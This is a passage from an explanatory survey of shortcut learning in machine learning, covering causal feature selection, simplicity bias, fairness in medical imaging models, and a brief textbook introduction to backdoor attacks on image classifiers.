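Even there, it concerns the worst case, and most changes are milder. Kostin and colleagues give an example with two causes of the target and two effects. In a new environment, both causes and one effect shift by an amount t, measured in standard deviations of the noise, while the way the other effect depends on the target stays the same. From their formulas, the mean squared errors are:

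| Shift t | All four features | Only the two causes | The causes and the stable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Using only the causes sacrifices some accuracy for safety, so it beats using everything only when t is above 2.4. It never beats using the causes and the stable effect together, which is just as safe and twice as accurate.

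### A test on 16 prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the argument on 16 tasks with tabular data, such as predicting income, diabetes or death in hospital. Each task had training data from some domains, such as certain states or groups of people, and test data from others. They used published research to sort the features:

- *Causal* features almost certainly affect the target, and the reverse is hard to argue. For diabetes, they include education and having smoked in the past.
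- *Arguably causal* features include all of these and others that may affect the target, such as obesity, which can also result from insulin treatment.
- *Anti-causal* features are effects of the target. Diabetes raises the risk of high blood pressure, for example.

They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. In all 16 tasks, the models with all features had the highest accuracy in both the old and new domains, within the margin of error. The models with arguably causal features came next, and those with causal features came last. The drop in accuracy from old to new domains was no smaller for causal features, and in seven tasks it was significantly larger.

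In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains. This is surprising, because models that used only anti-causal features did extremely badly in the new domains in two of the five. IRM and four related methods could run on only eight tasks, since the others did not have enough training domains, and they did not improve on ordinary models with the arguably causal features in any of the eight.

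The comparison with the strictly causal features is less informative than it looks, because the theory requires all the direct causes and such short lists almost certainly leave some out. To predict death in hospital, Nastl and Hardt selected 5 causal features out of 7,491, and in seven tasks the causal models did little more than predict the most common answer. The arguably causal features, which number 1,445 for the hospital task, are a fairer test. Models using them came much closer to the accuracy of models using the full set, and in 15 of the 16 tasks the two had an indistinguishable drop in accuracy. The arguably causal features still showed no advantage, although they might be expected to be safer.

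Nastl and Hardt also checked whether mistakes in their sorting of features could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added others to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random sets of features per task. Almost none of these sets did better than the full set. The exceptions were all in one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested improved accuracy in new domains, even though that skill is one of the clearest causes in the study.

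They dispute that the theory's assumptions are realistic for data like these, but not the theory itself. They point out that social scientists rarely expect causal effects to be the same everywhere. Smaller classes, for example, improved teaching results much more in Tennessee than in California.

### Why extra features helped

Nastl and Hardt suggest one explanation. If every domain contains the same kinds of cases in different proportions, they argue, the best possible classifier for one domain is also the best for the others, so a developer should use all the features to get as close to it as possible. This is true if the proportions change only with the features, but it can fail if they also change with the label. For example, a model given only the backgrounds in Waterbirds would need the opposite rule in a domain where most waterbirds were on land.

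Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) propose in *When Shift Happens* that hidden confounders are responsible. For example, a state's economic policy may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. If the policy is not in the data and differs between states, the relationship between income and food stamps will differ too, even though income is a genuine cause. Extra features can then help by carrying information about the policy, whether or not they cause anything. Reddy and colleagues also give an artificial example in which the target rises with a feature in every environment, but an ordinary model learns that the target falls as the feature rises.

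They repeated part of the comparison and report average accuracy in new domains:

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

The strictly causal features again did worst. But the difference between the other two sets was small, and their order was reversed for the neural network, so using every feature is not always best either.

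The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for hidden confounders in these datasets is indirect. Reddy and colleagues infer them because the features, the labels and the relationship between the two all differ between domains. That relationship could also differ without any hidden common cause, for example if a state changed its eligibility rules.

Later results fit the view that causal knowledge is more useful for guiding a model than for excluding features. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) trained models on patients aged 75 or younger and tested them on older ones. A model that used only causal variables kept a high accuracy, but a version that also used the other variables did better. *CAFE* (2026) used approximate causal structure to choose which new features to construct from existing ones. On American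 census data from other states and a later year, the resulting models kept 91 to 95% of their original performance. Features constructed from correlations alone did worse than the unprocessed features in two of three such tests. This shows that correlated features can do harm, but it does not contradict Nastl and Hardt, because *CAFE* treats causal structure as a preference, not a strict filter.

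A causal graph shows which relationships could change, but not how much they will. Some non-causal features are far less reliable than others. The position of a metal token can lose all its predictive value at a new hospital, whereas high blood pressure remains a sign of diabetes in most populations.

A few labelled examples from the new setting can supply some of the missing information. Kostin and colleagues propose training one model for each plausible set of stable features, plus one with all the features, then using the new examples to choose among the models or combine them. They prove for linear models that the number of examples needed grows as 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in error between the good and the bad candidates, and that no method can reliably succeed with fewer. Large shifts make Δ large, so fewer examples are needed when the wrong choice would do the most damage. In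 their example with two causes and two effects, four labelled examples were too few to choose well among eight candidates when the shift was moderate, but eight examples markedly reduced the error.

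## Simplicity bias: why training favours some cues over others

Causal analysis can identify cues that may fail in a new setting, but it does not explain why a network uses them. In Waterbirds, the type of bird fully determines the label, so a network could ignore the background and still fit every training image. The best-known explanation for why networks use the background anyway is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of trained networks to use simple features before complex ones. There are other explanations, and some networks rely on cues that are no simpler than the core feature.

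### When several rules fit equally well

Suppose a training set has only two examples. In one, the core feature is 1, the spurious feature is 10 and the label is 1. In the other, all three numbers have the opposite sign. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Many pairs of weights reproduce both labels exactly, so all of them have zero loss and ERM cannot choose between them:

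| Weight on core feature | Weight on spurious feature | Output for (1, 10) | Output for (1, −10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.0099 | 0.099 | 1 | −0.98 |

The last column is a new example in which the features conflict, and its correct label is 1.

The third row shows the rule that gradient descent finds. This standard training method repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If both weights start at zero, the weight on the spurious feature grows ten times as fast, because that feature is ten times as large. After training, the spurious feature supplies 99% of the output, and the model gets the new example wrong.

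A single conflicting example in the training set would rule out every row except the first. Waterbirds has 240 such images, but a large network can memorise them, so many different rules still fit the data.

### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by how many linear pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. A linear feature needs one, because a single threshold separates the classes. In a "slab" feature, the classes alternate as its value increases, so five slabs need four pieces.

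The researchers built datasets in which one linear feature and many slab features each predicted the label perfectly. To see which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which broke its connection with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the slab features made no difference, even when there were 249 of them. When they removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs perfectly, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

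The result was similar for pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, either a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

In another dataset, the networks used only the simpler, linear feature, even though it allowed only 95% accuracy and every seven-slab feature allowed 100%. They got about 95% of the test examples right, compared with 100% without that feature.

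A slab feature gives gradient descent only a weak signal at first. With three slabs, one class is in the middle and the other is at both ends, so the average value can be the same for both classes. A linear feature has a different average in each class, so gradient descent moves the weights in a consistent direction from the first step. Shah and colleagues proved a version of their result for a network with one hidden layer.

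The evidence for such extreme simplicity bias comes from artificial or partly artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute this reliance on artificial data to the lack of a general, rigorous definition of a feature. Networks trained on Waterbirds use the bird to some extent, so their bias is less extreme. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that spurious features in real data are simple.

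Whether a feature is simple also depends on how the input represents it. In the star-and-moon pictures described earlier, location predicts the shape only when horizontal and vertical position are combined, but a network that receives pixels can do this with a linear rule that adds up the brightness in two corners and subtracts the brightness in the other two. A cue can also be hard for people to see. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) studies largely imperceptible cues, mainly the traces that JPEG compression leaves in an image.

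### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses a broader idea than simplicity, *availability*, which is how easily a model can extract a feature from the input. It distinguishes this from *predictivity*, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data.

Their main experiment varied the two independently. Each example was built from two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of the core number matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut number matched it at most 90% of the time. The researchers multiplied each number by its own amplification factor, spread both across 100 inputs, and trained networks on 3,200 examples. They then tested each network on 900 combinations of the two numbers and compared it with the statistically best classifier,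 which may itself use the shortcut to some extent. Their "shortcut bias" is the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's reliance on it, so it differs from Li and colleagues' measure of the same name.

When both features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. The bias was larger in deeper networks, and larger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones.

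Size had a similar effect in pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square. ResNet-18, a common image network, relied more on the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. This may help explain why networks use backgrounds, which often fill more of a photograph than the object does.

Hermann and colleagues also tested this on images sampled from Waterbirds, keeping the bird 99% predictive. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where the bird and background conflicted fell much further than it would have for the best classifier. Enlarging the bird, or removing the background's colour or patches of it, raised accuracy on these images. These changes did not alter how often the background matched the label, so the result is good evidence that availability matters in realistic pictures.

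### Noisy core features and skewed data

If the core feature is sometimes wrong, even an ideal learner has a reason to use the cue. Suppose the core feature matches the label in 90% of examples and the cue matches it in 95%, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the cue is right 68% of the time, so the most accurate rule is to follow the cue. More data from the same source would not change this. The surgical ink on skin lesions may be a cue of this kind.

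In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) designed tasks that rule out both this explanation and simplicity bias. In these tasks, the core feature always determines the label through a linear rule, and the spurious feature is less reliable. Linear models trained by gradient descent still used the spurious feature, for two reasons.

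#### Geometric skew

The first reason is that small groups contain fewer difficult examples. Suppose the core feature is a score for how much a bird looks like a waterbird, positive for waterbirds and negative for landbirds, and the background is 1 for water and −1 for land. In the two large groups, the most ambiguous birds score 1 and −1. The small groups have fewer birds, and their most ambiguous ones score 3 and −3.

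Given enough time, gradient descent with the usual loss approaches the *max-margin classifier*. This is the rule with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, among those that give every training example an output of at least 1 in the right direction. A rule that uses only the bird's score needs a weight of 1. But weights of ½ on the score and ½ on the background also work:

- ambiguous waterbird on water: ½ × 1 + ½ = 1
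- least clear waterbird on land: ½ × 3 − ½ = 1

The squared weights sum to 1 for the first rule and ½ for the second, so the max-margin classifier is the second rule, which uses the background. It would misclassify a new waterbird on land with a score of 0.8, because 0.4 − 0.5 is negative. If the small groups also had birds with scores of 1 and −1, the classifier would ignore the background.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this a *geometric skew*. They found the pattern it depends on in real images, where classifying more examples required larger weights. They suspect this is because larger samples contain rarer and harder examples, but they did not prove it.

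#### Statistical skew

The second reason applies even when the max-margin classifier would ignore the cue. Suppose the core feature and the cue each take the value 1 or −1, the core feature always equals the label, and the cue equals the label 95% of the time. At the start of training, the cue's weight grows 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 times as fast as the core feature's. Later steps reduce the cue's weight relative to the core feature's, but these steps become tiny as the loss falls.

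In continuous training from zero weights with an exponential loss, which behaves much like the usual loss, the cue's weight soon falls to half the core feature's weight. Falling to one tenth takes about 200,000 times as long. When the cue has half the core feature's weight, a conflicting cue of normal strength does not change the model's answer, but a cue more than twice that strength does.

Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this *statistical skew* in an experiment with neural networks. They made two copies of each image, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that did not. They duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication adds no new images, so the geometry stayed the same. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were nevertheless more sensitive to changes in the cue, for both handwritten digits and photographs.

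### The neural tangent kernel

Much of the theory in this area uses the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a small training step on one input would change the network's output for another. If the value is large for two pictures with water in the background, training on one also shifts the network's output for the other.

In an extremely wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training, so researchers can calculate how training will proceed. They divide what the network has to learn into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with its own eigenvalue λ. With a squared loss, the fraction of a pattern's error that remains after time t is

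e^(−ηλt)

where η is the learning rate. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, 63% of the second pattern's error remains when only 1% of the first's does.

Hermann and colleagues used this kernel to argue that networks with ReLU units, a common type of nonlinear unit, inevitably favour the more available of two equally predictive features. Their analysis assumes a very wide two-layer network and little variation within each class, and it approximates the kernel with a quadratic. It gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size, because the difference first appears in a ninth derivative.

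They also proved that linear networks are unbiased, but only in a narrow sense. Their measure is based on how the shape of the learned function changes when one feature is rescaled, and in their setting a linear network can learn only one shape. With that shape, a feature that is ten times as large still has a hundred times as much influence, as in the two-example case above. Puli and colleagues' linear model, described earlier, also relied heavily on an enlarged cue.

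#### Why large clusters have more influence

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* analyses linear networks on data that form clusters, most of them dominated by the spurious feature. Larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. They also have more influence after training. If the clusters' centres lie at right angles to each other, the weight that the trained network gives to a cluster's direction has size

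πm / (V + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and V is the average variance within clusters. Taking m = 1 and two cluster sizes gives:

| Variance V | Weight for a cluster with 45% of the data | Weight for a cluster with 5% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.048 | 6.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 1.2 |

The imbalance nearly disappears when the clusters are tight, so it would not show up in an analysis like Hermann and colleagues', which assumes little variation within clusters. The result about speed assumes an infinitely wide network, while the result about final weights assumes only a linear network and a squared loss. Both results apply to shortcuts only if the data cluster by the spurious feature, as visualisations suggest the Waterbirds data do.

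Puli and colleagues attributed shortcut learning to the usual loss, which keeps rewarding larger margins after the model has classified every example correctly. *Margin control*, a proposed remedy, penalises large outputs to counter this. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* proves that as the penalty grows without limit, the balance between features approaches that of a squared loss, which still favours the larger clusters. Margin control therefore does not remove the preference in a linear network, though a moderate penalty might reduce it.

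The researchers then tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA. The "shortcut labels" fitted the patterns with large eigenvalues better than the true labels did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels based on the network's predictions. A cleaner test used digits with a small patch in the corner as the cue. The shortcut label fitted the large-eigenvalue patterns better when the patch was larger.

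### How an easy cue holds back the core feature

Learning the cue first does harm mainly when the core feature does not catch up later. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied such a case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. The label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input predicts it alone. A third input, the spurious feature, usually equals the label.

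In a two-layer ReLU network, the weight on the spurious feature grows exponentially and soon determines almost every answer. The network then classifies most examples with a large margin, so they contribute little to further training, and the network hardly learns the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the spurious feature is right and 0% where it is wrong. This happens even with roughly as much data as the network would need to learn the core feature if the spurious one were absent.

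The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In a simulation with 100 inputs and 10% exceptions, the core feature also remained weak. With a large enough share of exceptions, the network learned the core feature but kept the spurious one in a separate set of neurons. *Complexity Matters* (2024) had already reported similar behaviour in experiments, where simpler or more strongly correlated cues made the network learn the core feature more slowly and remained in the network afterwards.

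### Does batch size matter?

Full-batch training calculates each step from the whole training set, while mini-batch training uses a small random subset. Li and colleagues derive that full-batch training favours shortcuts and mini-batch training favours core features.

One analysis treats training as a game in which each example helps to train either a "core" or a "shortcut" part of the network. An example tends to switch to whichever option is reducing the loss more, and occasionally switches at random. In the long run, as random switches become very rare, every example trains the shortcut part under full-batch training and the core part under mini-batch training. The derivation assumes that the two parts already exist and are separate, and it limits how far each has been trained. It also assumes the switching rules rather than deriving them from gradient descent.

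Li and colleagues tested the prediction on coloured digits, where colour matched the class 90% of the time. Accuracy was 97.10% with full-batch training and 98.06% with batches of 128. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is weak evidence about reliance on colour because the test data came from the same distribution as the training data. Their plots of the networks' gradients support the theory more directly, since examples separated mainly by colour after full-batch training and mainly by digit class after mini-batch training.

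Other results suggest that training with mini-batches does not reliably prevent shortcut learning. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network learned the shortcut with mini-batches. Their proof requires large mini-batches, though, so it does not contradict Li and colleagues. Shah and colleagues tried different batch sizes, learning rates and other settings on the data with the 95% linear feature, but the networks that did best on validation data still ignored the perfect features.

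### Does a shortcut have to be easy to learn?

Hermann and colleagues note that "shortcut" often refers to a feature that a model easily latches onto. Adding this condition to Li and colleagues' very broad formal definition would narrow it, but requiring it of every shortcut would exclude some clear cases.

In the statistical skew example, the cue is as large as the core feature but less reliable, and a linear rule can use either. The cue is not obviously easier to learn, yet training gives it considerable weight. In the duplication experiment, the cue looked the same in both training sets, and only its frequency changed. A network might also use surgical ink that is harder to detect than the lesion if the ink provides extra information.

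An easy feature can also be the right one. If the task is to read the digit in Shah and colleagues' combined pictures, a network that ignores the photograph is doing what its developers want.

A useful measure of how easy a feature is must be independent of whether training leads a network to use it, as the size of a shape or the number of linear pieces is. If "easy" described any feature that a network learns to use, the condition would exclude nothing. For natural images, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes that it is still unclear what exactly makes a feature easy. Its own analysis of regression finds that reliance on a spurious feature depends partly on the strength of regularisation, which the developer chooses.

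Ease of learning therefore helps explain why networks learn shortcuts, but it should not be part of the definition of a shortcut. This matters in practice because methods that look for unwanted cues among what a network learns early can miss a cue that it learns late.

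## Bias: three meanings, and when a shortcut is also unfair

"Bias" can mean a learner's built-in preference for some rules over others, a distortion in how someone collected the data, or the unfair treatment of people. Each of these relates to shortcuts in a different way:

| Meaning | Example | Relation to shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| A learner's preference | Gradient descent gives more weight to a larger feature | Helps explain why a model uses a spurious feature |
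| Distorted data | Only the waterbird pictures have a photographer's signature | Creates a spurious correlation |
| Unfair treatment | A diagnostic model misses more disease in one group of patients than in another | Can result from a shortcut, but also has other causes |

A learner needs a preference to choose among rules that fit its training data equally well, so having one is not a fault in itself. Simplicity bias, for example, does harm only when the simple feature is spurious.

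### Historical bias

Even a perfectly representative dataset can contain patterns that developers don't want a model to reproduce, which researchers call *historical bias*. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats it as a world-induced correlation, like the one between waterbirds and water. People may object to the two correlations for different reasons, but the survey argues that they differ little technically. Methods developed to remove shortcuts or reduce unfairness could therefore be used for either purpose.

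An algorithm can treat the attribute "water" and the label "waterbird" in the same way as the attribute "woman" and the label "nurse". In both cases, the attribute is correlated with the label and the developer wants the model to rely on it less.

The exchange is less safe when the labels record an injustice. A waterbird photographed on land still has the correct label. But suppose a company rejected qualified women for years, and a model learns from its records to predict who gets hired. If the model had perfect worst-group accuracy, with 100% for both women and men, it would reproduce every unfair rejection. Methods that use the labels to measure success cannot fix this, so someone has to correct the labels or choose a different target.

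### Two measures of fairness

Let A be a person's group, Y the true label and Ŷ the model's answer. Two common measures of fairness are:

- *Statistical parity*: P(Ŷ = 1 | A) is the same for every group, so the model gives a positive answer equally often in each.
- *Separation*, also called *equalised odds*: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y, A) is the same for every group, so the model has the same error rates in each.

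These match the two independence conditions that Veitch and colleagues derived for counterfactually invariant models, except that the variable is a person's group instead of a film's genre. As in that work, imposing the wrong condition does harm. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of breast cancer, which is much more common in women. Statistical parity would require a model to diagnose it at the same rate in men and women.

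They also cite a proof that if a model satisfies statistical parity, its error rates on two groups must add up to at least the difference in how common the disease is in those groups. If 30% of one group and 10% of the other have the disease, the error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points. A perfect model would fail statistical parity in this case, so medical studies often compare error rates instead.

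### A shortcut that harms no group

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* mentions a model that predicted the quality of sheet-metal products from sensor data. The model relied on production speed, which was irrelevant, instead of the forces on the metal. This shortcut could cost a factory money, but it does not treat any group of people unfairly.

A cue that has nothing to do with people's identity can still cause unfairness if it is more common in some groups than in others. In *"Shortcuts" Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023) point out that a model can disadvantage a group even without patients' race, sex or age as inputs. Their examples of spurious features include chest tubes and the markers on portable X-rays. *ShortKit-ML* gives another example, the scanner model, which can strongly predict whether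 a scan is labelled "hip fracture".

The metal tokens in the pneumonia scans could have the same effect. In the earlier invented example, a network that used only the token ranked hospital B's pneumonia patients too low. If most of hospital B's patients belonged to one ethnic group, the network would systematically miss disease in that group, and Bell and Wang's harmfulness frame would apply to its reliance on the token.

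### An unfair model that uses only core features

Suppose a model looks only at the lungs and finds every severe case of pneumonia but only half of the mild ones. One group of 100 pneumonia patients has 80 severe and 20 mild cases, while another has 20 severe and 80 mild cases. The model misses 10 patients in the first group and 40 in the second, so its error rate is four times as high in the second group, even though it uses no spurious feature and gives patients with the same lungs the same answer.

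Some people would call this model fair because it treats similar patients alike. Others would call it unfair because one group gets much less benefit from it. Both sides could agree on every fact about the model, including whether it uses a shortcut, and still disagree about whether it is fair.

Petersen and colleagues discuss real causes of such differences. For example, breast or fat tissue can obscure part of an image, which makes diagnosis harder in some groups. They argue that the model should then be less confident about those patients.

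Some methods for removing shortcuts force a model's internal representation to have the same distribution in every group. In this example, such a method would have to represent some mild cases in one group like severe cases in the other. Two patients with equally severe disease could then get different predictions because of their group. Petersen and colleagues see more promise in collecting more data from the groups with worse results and checking their labels.

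### An attribute that a model encodes but does not use

A model *encodes* an attribute if someone can infer it from the model's internal representation. Encoding is often unavoidable. A model that predicts breast cancer accurately will give higher scores to women on average, so its representation must contain some information about sex. Petersen and colleagues conclude that encoding alone is not a fairness violation.

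*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether six pretrained image models encoded patient attributes without using them. Kim, Kim and colleagues used 230,697 X-rays from one Boston hospital, with 10 findings, such as pneumonia, and 24 patient attributes. For each attribute, they subtracted the part of the representation that a linear function of the attribute could predict, then retrained a linear classifier for each finding.

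They measured the results with AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a finding than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Attribute | AUROC for predicting the attribute | Average fall in AUROC for findings after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
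| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The models encoded sex best of these three, but removing it made almost no difference. Removing age, which they also encoded strongly, lowered AUROC by 0.012. The strength of the statistical association between an attribute and a finding explained about half of the variation in how much AUROC fell. Taking into account how strongly the models encoded the attribute explained less than one additional percentage point.

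Removing race also barely changed the average gap in AUROC between the best and worst of four racial groups, which fell from 0.071 to 0.070. Part of this gap may be due to chance, because some groups were small and the average AUROC was similar in all four.

The procedure removed only linear information. A more flexible model could still predict sex (AUROC 0.97) and race (AUROC 0.91) from the altered representation. A nonlinear classifier might therefore have used information that these classifiers could not.

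#### Ranking and thresholds

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found what looks like the opposite. They removed linear information about sex, race and age from two pretrained models and measured how often the resulting classifiers labelled sick patients healthy. With BiomedCLIP, this error rate was 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group before removal, and 5.4 points higher afterwards. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. The results for race were inconclusive.

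The two studies measured different things. If a model lowers every young patient's disease score by the same amount, the ranking within that group does not change, so its AUROC stays the same, but fewer young patients reach the threshold for a diagnosis. The model then misses more disease in young people, and comparing AUROC between age groups will not show this. Askari and Golnari also used nonlinear classifiers, which could explain some of the difference between the studies' results.

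This distinction matters in a much larger study, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), which compared 117 chest X-ray classifiers built on nine public image models. At each of the two hospitals with data on race, no classifier's AUROC differed statistically significantly between racial groups. But when the same threshold was used for everyone, false positive rates differed significantly between these groups in 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. In the median classifier, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 scans without the finding at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

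The pattern also held for 299 other classifiers, including some built on image models trained on equal numbers of scans from each racial category. Balancing the data at that stage was therefore not enough to remove the gaps.

The AUROC results do not prove that the classifiers ranked every group equally well. At the first hospital, a gap typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant, so the test could have missed smaller gaps. The false alarms could come from a demographic shortcut or from a real difference between the patients, and Lotfinia and colleagues do not identify which. They suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model, but they did not test this as a remedy.

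### Age as a genuine risk factor

Many diseases become more common with age, so it may be reasonable for a model to use age. But a model can also rely on age too much and miss a disease in patients whose age is unusual for that disease. A definition that sorts features into "relevant" and "irrelevant" doesn't cover this problem, because age is relevant but gets too much weight.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, therefore define a shortcut differently, as an effect of a sensitive attribute that changes fairness without considerably improving performance. The user decides what "considerably" means. This definition is useful for age but too narrow for shortcuts in general, since it would exclude the sheet-metal model.

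#### How shortcut testing works

Their method, *shortcut testing*, varies how strongly a model encodes an attribute and checks whether fairness changes as a result. For age, the steps are:

1. Build a network with a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a "head", which turns those numbers into a diagnosis.
2. Add a second head that predicts age from the same numbers. During training, multiply its effect on the feature extractor by a positive factor to strengthen the encoding of age, or by a negative factor to weaken it.
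3. Train models with 25 different factors and five random seeds for each, which gives 125 models.
4. Freeze each feature extractor and train a new linear model to predict age from its output. A smaller error means stronger encoding.
5. Measure how much each diagnostic model's true and false positive rates change with the patient's age.
6. Calculate the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness across the models, leaving out any that diagnose too poorly.

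Brown and colleagues first applied this to effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. An ordinary effusion model encoded age weakly. The linear model's predictions were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the mean age and 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age.

In the original data, patients with effusion were about three years older on average than those without. The researchers made a biased dataset by preferentially dropping older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, which increased the difference to 11 years. In a balanced dataset, the ages roughly matched. The researchers then tested a model for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and one for skin conditions, including acne.

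In the table, a positive correlation means that models with stronger encoding were less fair:

| Condition | Attribute | Training data | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | Age | Original | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion | Age | Biased | 0.67 | Below 0.001 |
| Effusion | Age | Balanced | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Cardiomegaly | Race (Black or White) | Original | 0.47 | Below 0.001 |
| Acne | Age | Original | 0.18 | 0.075 |

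The effusion results are good evidence that the method works, because the correlation rose when the researchers strengthened the link between age and disease and disappeared when they removed that link. In the biased dataset, weakening the encoding of age roughly halved the unfairness and only slightly reduced performance. For cardiomegaly, some models were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

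How strongly a model encoded age would, on its own, have been a poor guide to how much its performance varied with age. Among models that encoded age about equally strongly, performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life after training on balanced data and 47% per decade after training on biased data.

The acne result is harder to interpret. Acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and it missed more acne in older patients. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut does not appear to be the cause. Other possible causes include differences in how a condition looks, poor labels and missing data. But the correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, so the result does not rule out a shortcut.

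The method shows whether a shortcut is statistically detectable, but doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does. Brown and colleagues also warn that the method can mislead if the factors do not change the encoding over a wide enough range, or if some groups are too small to measure fairness reliably.

### Does fairness carry over to new hospitals?

Removing a demographic shortcut can make a model fairer at the hospital that supplied its data without making it fairer elsewhere. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from the Boston hospital that Kim and colleagues studied. They varied the diagnostic task, the demographic attribute, the training method and its settings, then tested the models on five other X-ray datasets.

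With ordinary training, error rates differed by as much as 30 percentage points between age groups. Several methods nearly closed such gaps at the original hospital with little loss in AUROC. One was GroupDRO, which Sagawa and colleagues had tested on Waterbirds. This supports the claim that the two fields can use each other's methods.

The improvement did not reliably carry over. For 16 combinations of task and attribute, Yang and colleagues checked whether the models that were fairer in Boston were also fairer elsewhere. The correlation was 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, where the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative and three more were only weakly positive.

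A gap between women and men can appear when a model is used on data from a new place. One model trained on Californian data was about equally likely to call sick women and sick men healthy when tested on Californian data. On the Boston scans, the rate of this error rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 points for men.

When Yang and colleagues chose models using only data from the original hospital, picking the one that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller fairness gaps elsewhere, on average, than picking the one that was fairest at that hospital. Kim and colleagues found that how strongly a model encodes an attribute reveals little about whether the model uses it. Both findings can hold because Kim and colleagues compared different attributes within the same models, whereas Yang and colleagues compared different models for the same task and attribute. A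 model can encode sex strongly without using it, but weaker encoding can still help in choosing between otherwise similar models.

Weaker encoding is not always better. Yang and colleagues note that sex is a direct causal factor in breast cancer, so a model should rely on it as much as its true effect justifies. Equalising error rates also had a drawback. When the task was to recognise scans with no disease, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in *calibration*, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. A predicted risk of 20% could then correspond to different actual frequencies in different groups.

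## Backdoors and adversarial examples: spurious features in security

The metal tokens in hospital scans and the water behind birds were unintentional spurious features, but an attacker can also plant one on purpose. In a *backdoor attack*, someone tampers with the training data so that a chosen pattern, the *trigger*, later controls the model's output. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model give a wrong output, and making one requires no tampering with the training data.

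### How a backdoor works

Suppose an attacker adds a small coloured square to a few of an image classifier's training pictures and labels those pictures "dog". The classifier learns to recognise animals from the unaltered pictures, and it learns from the altered ones that the square means "dog". It will then usually label a picture of a horse correctly, but it will label the same picture "dog" if the square is added.

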